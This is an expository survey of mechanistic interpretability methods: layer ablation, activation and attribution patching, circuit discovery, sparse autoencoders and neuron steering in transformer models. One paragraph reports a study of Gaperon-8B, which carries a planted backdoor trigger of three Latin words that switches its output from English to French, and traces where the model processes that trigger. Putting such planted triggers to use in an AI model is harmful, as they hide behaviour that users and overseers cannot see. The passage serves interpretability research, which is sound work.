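Hase and colleagues noted that it would be surprising if many layers could store the same fact, because earlier work had found that swapping arbitrary layers greatly damages a transformer. Swapping adjacent layers does much less harm. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted a layer by skipping it, so the residual stream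 passed through unchanged, and swapped two layers by running the later one first.

On ordinary text, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without any retraining. The damage depended heavily on depth:

- **First layer:** deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model, leaving predictions spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues think this layer works as an extension of the embedding, so that later layers cannot function without it. The 72% to 95% range evidently doesn't cover this case.
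- **Middle layers:** the models tolerated both interventions well, and swaps did less harm than deletions.
- **Last layers:** interventions again did more damage. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier reported similar results for deleting layers. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other hardly changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

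A model that keeps 95% of the original's top predictions per token can still differ from it often over a short passage. If mismatches were independent, it would match the original on all of the next 20 tokens only 36% of the time. A layer can also have a small average effect on ordinary text but matter greatly for a few tokens. For example, a layer that copies names might make a difference only when a name comes next.

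Swapping two layers also tests something different from deleting one. Both layers still run after a swap, so a small effect suggests that their order matters little, not that either can be removed. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways of choosing which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Choosing by how similar the layers' internal representations were led to removing layer 7, which raised perplexity by 9.6%. Choosing by how little the output changed when two layers were swapped led to removing layer 17, which raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%.

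Deleting layers one at a time can't show that they are idle, because other layers may cover for the missing one. The way to check is to delete several together. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, did this on a large scale, evaluating about 53,000 reduced versions of four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as one group and tried every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model). If $c(S)$ is the rise in loss after removing the set of groups $S$, the interaction between two groups is

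$$c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

Suppose removing either of two groups alone raises the loss by 0.1, but removing both raises it by 0.5. The interaction is 0.3, and testing each group separately would badly understate what the pair contributes.

Su and colleagues found a few critical layer groups in each model, usually at the start. Removing any one of these groups more than doubled perplexity. Llama-3.1-8B had three among its 16 groups, and Gemma-3-4B had five among its 17. For the remaining groups, the average interaction was positive, strongest between neighbours, and close to zero for groups more than about 10 layers apart. Removing two nearby groups together therefore usually did more damage than expected from removing each one separately.

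The interaction persisted when a removed layer was replaced with its average contribution to the residual stream. This makes it unlikely that the interaction arose only because later layers were missing a constant they depended on.

The damage adds up quickly as more layers are removed. Even the best choice of 8 layers to remove from the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6. When Su and colleagues fitted a linear map to replace each run of missing layers, the best choice gave 22.2. Since a single matrix multiplication per run recovered a good part of the lost performance, some of what those layers compute must be fairly simple. The maps didn't replace all of it, though, as perplexity was still well above 13.7.

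### Concentrated and spread effects in larger models

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found an unusually concentrated effect in how Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, puts words together. Busigin and Pinter took words that the model normally receives as one token, split them in two, and measured how closely the model's internal vector for the split word matched its vector for the whole word near the end of the model. The similarity was 0.91 for "Po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

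The two splits end in the same piece, so the stream at that piece is identical before layer 0 and patching it there has no effect. Busigin and Pinter patched components at this position from successful words into failed ones, using 6,409 such pairs. Patching components in layer 0 had no effect. In layer 1, patching the attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component in any layer. Patching three of its heads together closed 39%, although patching one of them alone closed 17% and patching the other two as a pair closed only 7%.

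For pairs that shared the first piece instead, patching the layer 1 attention output closed 1% of the gap, and patching the layer 1 MLP block closed 53%. This contrast is fairly convincing evidence that attention brings information about the first piece to the second and the MLP block combines them. The same patch to layer 1 attention closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

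This is strong evidence of concentration, but Busigin and Pinter selected pairs with a large difference in success, and they measured similarity inside the model instead of a change in its output. The similarity does correlate with the model's output. Split words in the top fifth by similarity led to the same most likely next token as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. Across the twelve models they tested, the number of layers involved ranged from 1 to 5 in models with one common way of encoding token positions and from 5 to 10 in models with another.

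Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. Its developers had planted a trigger in its training data, three Latin words (nine tokens) that switch the model's output from English to French. The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored activations, with five noise samples for each of 100 prompts.

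Restoring the residual stream at all nine trigger positions recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0, as it had to. Restoring only the last position recovered little at first, then rose steeply through layers 3 to 7. The signal had to reach that position eventually, because the model makes its prediction there, but most of it had arrived within the first quarter of the model.

No single head was mainly responsible for moving it. The strongest head in layers 3 to 6 recovered about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%. The MLP block in the last layer recovered 62% on its own, but as with the "Prize" neuron, that score includes the effects of earlier components. The behaviour was therefore concentrated at one position and in the final conversion to French, but spread over many heads when the model recognised the trigger.

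## Ranking components and counting how many matter

Once a sweep over the residual stream has narrowed the search to a few layers and positions, the next step is to patch the components there one at a time and rank them by how much each changes the logit difference. The ranking should ignore the sign of the change, because otherwise heads that lower the logit difference, such as 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, rank below heads with no effect.

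GPT-2 small has 156 components, so a full sweep takes 156 patched runs per prompt pair, or 2,028 if it treats each of 13 token positions separately. This takes little compute for such a small model, but the number of runs grows with the number of units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt, each of which would need its own run.

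### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces these separate runs with an estimate. Let $m(a)$ be the logit difference when one component has activation $a$ and everything after it recomputes as usual. The estimated effect of a patch is the change in the activation times the gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{old}}}$$

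Here $a_{\text{old}}$ is the activation in the run that receives the patch and $a_{\text{new}}$ is the activation from the other prompt. Suppose a head's output has two numbers, the patch changes them from (1, 4) to (3, 3), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2.

One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units it covers. Patching every head at every position individually in GPT-2 XL, on a 100-token prompt, would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster in this case.

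The formula extends a straight line from $a_{\text{old}}$, so it is exact only if the logit difference changes linearly on the way to $a_{\text{new}}$. **Integrated gradients** allow for a curve by averaging the gradient at $S$ points along the way:

$$(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=0}^{S-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{old}} + \frac{s}{S}(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})}$$

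Doing this separately for each head loses most of the speed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts ten steps at about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion or more parameters. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposes a faster version, EAP-IG, which moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in a few steps and averages the gradients for all units at once. The amount of compute no longer depends on the number of units, but activations throughout the model change together at each step, so the average doesn't describe the effect of patching one component while the rest are held fixed.

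**Relevance patching (RelP)**, from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2025), keeps attribution patching's activation difference and single backward pass but replaces the gradient. At nonlinear steps, it uses rules from an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For example, it treats the scale factor in a normalisation step as a constant. The estimate therefore depends less on the slope at one point, and it takes roughly as much compute as attribution patching.

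### When the gradient misses a real effect

Researchers can easily catch components that attribution patching overrates by patching the top candidates directly, but they are unlikely to check the ones it underrates. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why it underrates components.

**Saturated attention.** A head calculates each attention weight from a score, the dot product of a *query* vector from the position that reads and a *key* vector from the position it reads. If a patch changes only one key, the weight follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-x})$ for a score $x$. If the score falls from 6 to −6, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate of the change is 12 × 0.0025, or about 0.03. Averaging the slope at ten points with the formula above gives an estimate of 0.99.

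Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes. On a prompt about cities and countries, the method removed most of the false negatives among attention units in Pythia-12B.

**Cancellation.** A component may raise the logit difference directly and lower it through later components. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overstating the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Using many prompt pairs also helps, because the two effects rarely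 cancel on all of them.

The estimates can also be poor when the change is large. Nanda found that the estimates for GPT-2 small were good for head outputs and most whole-layer outputs but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block. This is probably because later layers normalise the stream before using it, and a change that is large relative to the stream also changes the scale factor.

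Zhang and Wang measured the errors more widely, on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five heads, neurons or MLP outputs with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Combinations | Error of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, with names swapped | 5 | 15% to 22% |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 4 | 7% to 44% |
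| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42% to 69% |

The corruption may explain part of the gap between tasks, since the last two tasks used a random token in place of a word. Ten-step integrated gradients cut the error from 18% to 3% on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, but only from 52% to 41% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. A more careful gradient evidently can't replace patching for factual recall.

According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the logit difference through the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which uses the curvature of the whole network. This reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large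 for a single step. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

Errors in estimated effect sizes matter less if they don't change the ranking. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, 19 of the top 20 heads by activation patching were also in the top 20 by attribution patching. The exception was head 4.11, which ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. Attribution patching understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left out one of the ten most important.

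To check whether a ranking has missed anything, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining units. They compare the subsets that contain a given unit with those that don't, which lets them put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still undetected.

### Searching over connections

Ranking components doesn't show which ones pass information to each other, so researchers patch edges. They change what one component receives from an earlier one, while every other component still receives the earlier one's original output. A head in GPT-2 small has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values, and each takes in the outputs of the embedding and all components in earlier layers. Including the edges into the MLP blocks and the final output, the model has 32,491 edges.

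ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), removes edges one by one:

1. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the activation from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how much further the model's output has moved from the original, usually by KL divergence.
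4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

On the task of completing a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. Earlier manual work had already identified all 68. The threshold largely determines the size of such a circuit, because a lower threshold keeps more edges.

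The order in which ACDC tests components also affects which ones it keeps. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" and either one is enough. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because this causes no change, and then keeps the second, because the behaviour now depends on it. The final circuit works, but it contains only one of the two heads that the model uses.

ACDC also needs at least one run per edge, which makes it slow for large models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) trains all the decisions together. Each edge gets a mask value $z$ between 0 and 1, and the later component receives a mixture:

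$$z \cdot a_{\text{clean}} + (1-z) \cdot a_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective rewards outputs close to the full model's and penalises the number of edges kept. By the end of training, each mask is either 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues report circuits in GPT-2 that are as faithful as those found by earlier methods but have fewer than half the edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, they found two circuits that each left out more than 99.96% of the edges. That model has about 3.9 million edges if they are counted the same way as in GPT-2 small, so each circuit had at most about 1,550.

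Comparing these percentages across models is misleading. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a circuit of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a larger model. The 68 edges that are 0.2% of GPT-2 small would be 0.002% of CodeLlama-13B.

### Reading a count from a curve

To find out how many units matter, researchers have to run the selected ones together. Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when the units in set $S$ work normally and all others are ablated. If $N$ is the set of all units and $C$ is the proposed circuit, then

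$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every unit is ablated, and $N \setminus C$ is everything except the circuit. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model has 0, the circuit alone has 3.4, and the model without the circuit has 1. Faithfulness is 85% and completeness is 25%. A lower completeness score is better, and 25% means that a quarter of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

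The experimenter then keeps the top 5 units, the top 10, and so on, and computes each set's faithfulness on prompts not used in the ranking. Plotting faithfulness against the number of units kept gives a curve that shows the size of the smallest adequate circuit. The table gives an invented example for 144 heads, with sets of random heads for comparison.

| Heads kept | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 144 |
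|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 31% | 62% | 84% | 108% | 97% | 100% |
| Random | 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 22% | 100% |

The smallest circuit that reaches 80% has between 11 and 20 heads, and the smallest that reaches 95% has between 21 and 30. Testing the sizes within each range gives the exact number. Because the answer depends on the level, it is best to choose the level before looking at the curve. The value of 108% can arise when the circuit includes the helpful heads but not yet the harmful ones. The curve can fall again after this peak, so the size to report is the smallest one beyond which the curve stays above the chosen level.

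As with any such search, the result is only an upper limit, and it holds only for the ablation method used.

### The circuit for the Mary and John sentence

Wang and colleagues found their circuit of 26 heads by using path patching to work backwards from the output. This method replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, so some later components receive the new value and others receive the original. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names.

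Wang and colleagues first patched the direct route from each head to the logits. Replacing the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) greatly lowered the logit difference, while replacing the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) raised it. They then searched for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Tracing back one more step, they found the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads with information about the repeated name.

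| Type of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this information to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
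| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

To check that the name movers copy, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Changing what the detecting heads pass on about the position of the first "John" had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8% as much. The circuit therefore relies mainly on where the repeated name first appeared.

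To test the whole set, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head with its mean output over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. (They divide by the full model's value without subtracting a fully ablated baseline.)

The count of 26 leaves out the MLP blocks, which remained intact. With these included, the tested model used 38 of its 156 components. The model still performed well with any single MLP block after the first ablated, but it could not do the task with all of them ablated.

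High faithfulness alone wasn't enough to single out this circuit. A simpler version with 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. To tell the two apart, Wang and colleagues used a stricter form of completeness. They removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |\,m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)\,|$$

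If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing any set of heads $K$ from both should affect them alike. Wang and colleagues could not test all of the roughly 67 million subsets of the 26-head circuit. When they removed random sets or whole types of head, the 26-head circuit did well and the 13-head version did clearly worse. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible, they found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 13-head version did about as badly on this test. The larger circuit is a better account than the smaller one, but it still leaves out something important.

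They also checked whether any of the 26 heads didn't belong in the circuit. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. With that set removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case.

In a last test, Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

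### Why single effects don't add up

The three name movers have the largest helpful direct effects, but removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Even without such compensation, the effect of removing two heads together can be far from the sum of their separate effects. The table gives the share of the behaviour lost in three invented cases.

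| How heads A and B combine | Remove A | Remove B | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Either is enough | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both are necessary | 100% | 100% | 200% | 100% |

Denoising reverses the last two rows: restoring one head recovers 100% if either is enough, and nothing if both are necessary.

Attribution patching can't detect such interactions, because its estimates are additive by construction. For example, its score for an attention layer is exactly the sum of the scores for the layer's heads. Measuring the interactions properly requires patching multiple heads at once, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads before counting any larger groups.

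Interactions also make the top-ranked heads a poor choice of circuit. Suppose heads A and B carry the same information, so that restoring either or both recovers 70% of the behaviour, and head C independently recovers the other 30%. Ranking the heads individually puts A and B first, but together they recover only 70%, whereas A and C recover all of it. On the faithfulness curve, recovering 95% of the behaviour would appear to require three heads, when two are enough. Learning a mask can avoid this error because it evaluates each edge in the context of the others.

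### Density on ordinary text

All these counts start from a task that researchers chose because the model does it well and the right answer is clear. The two Barcelona studies of Wikipedia text avoid that choice, which also rules out patching, since an ordinary sentence has no obvious corrupted version. Kervadec and colleagues instead chose edges by the size of the vectors they carry and set the rest to zero. They then measured the error as the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions:

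$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t} |P_{\text{full}}(t) - P_{\text{subgraph}}(t)|$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues defined density as the area under the curve that plots this error against the share of edges kept. An error that fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 would give a density of 0.5. Most inputs had mid-range densities, but the spread was wide. In OLMo2-7B, an unfinished sentence about a music review had a density of 0.5, and one about the history of mathematics in economics had a density of 0.8.

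With the improved search in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, the error instead fell steeply as the subgraph grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, and only slowly after that. At 0.1%, where the subgraph could already recover the most likely token, about 80% of its edges in Qwen3-14B were in the early and early-middle layers. Only half were attention edges, although these make up over 99% of the full graph. Larger subgraphs included more attention edges and more edges from later layers.

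Much of this small core was the same across inputs. In Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the components accounted for 80% of the edges across the dataset. For a random pair of inputs, about half of the components in either core were in both. So a good part of what a model needs for any one prediction is probably general-purpose.

The studies found different overall levels of density, but the same factors affected density in both. Inputs that needed more edges in one model tended to need more in others, with average correlations of 0.48 in the earlier study and 0.52 in the later one. Predictions of rarer words needed more edges, as did uncertain predictions, though the relationship with uncertainty was weak. A single sparsity figure for a model doesn't show this variation between inputs.

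Both estimates may overstate density. The size of a vector is only a rough guide to its effect on the output, and setting edges to zero does damage beyond removing their information, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole difference between these estimates and those for task circuits. In a graph of five million edges, 0.1% is still about 5,000 edges, compared with the 68 that ACDC kept for the date task.

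Part of this difference arises because Kervadec and colleagues count each pair of positions as a separate edge, while an ACDC edge covers all positions. More of it comes from how the excluded edges are treated. In ACDC, they still carry activations from another sentence about a range of years, so the 68 edges only have to supply what distinguishes the two prompts. When the excluded edges carry zeros, the remaining ones have to supply everything.

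## Choosing between heads, neurons, learned features and sparse weights

How sparse a circuit looks depends on which units the researcher counts. GPT-2 small has 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks), and its MLP blocks contain 36,864 neurons in total. Removing one MLP block removes 0.6% of the components but 8.3% of the neurons. A circuit of 12 neurons, one from each block, contains only 0.03% of the neurons but involves every MLP block.

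Smaller units let a researcher leave out the parts of a head or block that a task doesn't need. But the resulting circuit is small only if the model's computation aligns with the chosen units, and there are good reasons to doubt that it aligns with neurons.

### Superposition

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "the subject is plural". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so counting neurons is not the same as counting features. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction in its activations and letting these directions overlap.

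For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87) \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

A later component can measure a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both look half as strong as they are. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

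The first of the two numbers changes whenever any of the three features appears, so a unit that holds it responds to all three. In a real model, one feature's direction may involve thousands of neurons, so a behaviour that depends on a single feature could appear to need thousands of units.

### Circuits made of learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to recover the separate features. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

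$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the learned direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active on any one input. There are usually many more features than numbers in $x$.

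A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Researchers can therefore trace a circuit through the transcoder's features instead of the block's neurons.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to find circuits for subject-verb agreement. Their prompts came in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for different verb forms. They treated every autoencoder feature at every token position as a unit, estimated its effect from gradients, and kept the units above a threshold. They then set every other unit to its mean value. For comparison, they did the same with neurons.

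| Model | Features for most of the behaviour | Neurons for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

By count, the feature circuits are about 15 times smaller than the neuron circuits in Pythia-70M and about 100 times smaller in Gemma-2-2B. As shares of all available units, they are about 960 and 800 times smaller, because the autoencoders have 64 features for every neuron in Pythia-70M and 8 in Gemma-2-2B. Counts are safer for this comparison, since training a wider autoencoder can shrink the share even if the circuit has as many features as before.

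The counts for feature circuits may also include error terms, which Marks and colleagues say can't be fairly compared with neurons. Each error term counts as one unit but is a whole vector, with 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model and limited how much of its performance any circuit could recover. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences used different ones.

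The circuits interpreted by hand were smaller and recovered much less of the models' behaviour. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", they had 86 units in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause between the subject and its verb, and others promote the matching verb form. This is a plausible account of how the models solve the task, but it leaves out about four fifths of the behaviour.

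Even with good features, the connections between them can be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* replaced the MLP block of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters with a transcoder. It then calculated the direct connection between every pair of units, such as from an input token to an output token. One of the about 331 million connections strongly promotes "utions" after the token "IN", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Such a connection probably arises because many pairs of units have to connect through the same 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

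Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01. The remaining 30% is still about 99 million connections, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. So rewriting a model in more interpretable units can reduce the share of connections that matter while greatly increasing their number.

### Neurons before and after the down-projection

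In their comparison, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of a model's internal vectors, including the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, rather than a neuron of an MLP block as defined earlier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement task with both kinds of neuron and found that the choice of neuron explains much of autoencoders' apparent advantage.

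In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they tested, each MLP block has 14,336 neurons. The matrix that maps their activations back into the residual stream, called the down-projection, produces an output vector of 4,096 numbers:

$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_{k=1}^{14{,}336} h_k\, w_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is the vector that this neuron writes. Suppose a task depends on one neuron. Its activation is a single number, but $w_k$ usually has 4,096 nonzero entries, so the neuron affects every coordinate of the output vector. A researcher can therefore find a circuit of one unit when counting activations, but may need thousands when counting output coordinates.

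A more general reason to prefer the activations is that the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each one separately, so mixing them together would change what the block computes. This makes them a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. The residual stream has no such structure, because rotating its coordinates and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior essentially unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream, or of an MLP output, to be meaningful.

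Arora and colleagues used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs of each type to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits when the researchers ranked neurons by integrated gradients. Ranking the neurons by relevance patching removed this difference, and circuits of about 200 neurons were then nearly perfectly faithful and complete. Activations also gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and when the researchers ranked units without using matched prompts.

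These 200 units may include fewer than 200 different neurons, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. In a larger circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 counts three times because it appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, or about 2.3 million pairs of a neuron and a position in this five-word sentence. The 200 units contain at most 0.04% of the neurons and make up about 0.009% of the pairs. Both percentages are correct, but only if the numerator and the total treat positions in the same way.

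The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The ablation covers only neurons, so the attention heads still work normally and can still carry information from "secretaries" to the end of the sentence. The circuit also has far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

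To test whether such neurons have recognisable roles, they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling one particular neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The tidy grouping is less impressive because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, but the effect of the single neuron doesn't depend on that choice.

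Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should fully explore MLP neurons before turning to learned features, and should compare new methods for learning features against an MLP neuron baseline. Neurons need no extra training and leave no error term. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. In the study by Marks and colleagues, human raters found autoencoder features much easier to interpret than neurons, although that study used the broader definition of a neuron.

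Subject-verb agreement may also be a favourable case for neurons. Whether a noun is plural matters in almost every English sentence, so training probably favours having neurons dedicated to it. A rare fact may be more likely to share its neurons with other features.

### Steering a model through a few neurons

Some studies look for a few neurons that can change a behaviour when given new values, which researchers call steering. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this with an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a fixed set of hidden units. They wanted to switch its next verb from singular to plural, or the reverse, by changing as few units as possible. If $h$ is the vector of hidden units at the subject of the sentence, they replaced it with

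$$\hat h = (1-m)\odot h + m \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, $m$ is 1 for each unit to change and 0 for the rest, and $b$ has the new values. Gradient descent learned both $m$ and $b$. The training objective rewarded the other verb form and penalised the number of units changed, with a further penalty for disturbing predictions elsewhere in the text.

De Cao and colleagues switched the model's preferred verb form in 89% of cases by changing 5 of its 1,300 hidden units. The other units barely changed afterwards, and most of the altered units did not keep their new values. The researchers suggest that the altered units set the singular or plural information at the subject, while other parts of the model store it until the verb. If so, the units that can control the behaviour are only some of those that produce it.

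Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, applied a related idea to transformers. They worked with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 12 tasks, such as translating a word into French or picking out the fruit from three words. A prompt with ten worked examples shows the model what to do, while a prompt with none usually leaves it unable to tell. Their method tries to produce the effect of the examples by changing a few neurons:

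1. Measure each neuron's average activation with and without the worked examples, and take the difference $a'$.
2. Estimate from gradients which neurons would most increase the score of the right answer if $a'$ were added to them, and start with the best $n$.
3. Adjust both the choice of neurons and a scale factor $s$ for each one, so that adding $s \times a'$ makes the right answers as likely as possible. The number of neurons may not exceed $n$.
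4. Add these amounts to the model's activations on new prompts without examples.

The "neurons" in this study are the coordinates of each attention head's output at the last token position, before the head writes to the residual stream. With 64 of them, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 3% to 98% on six tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, and from 4% to 87% on six whose answer doesn't. Scaling the best starting neurons by one common factor gave only 65% and 53%, which suggests the neurons interact strongly. Across the tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were often enough to bring out the behaviour.

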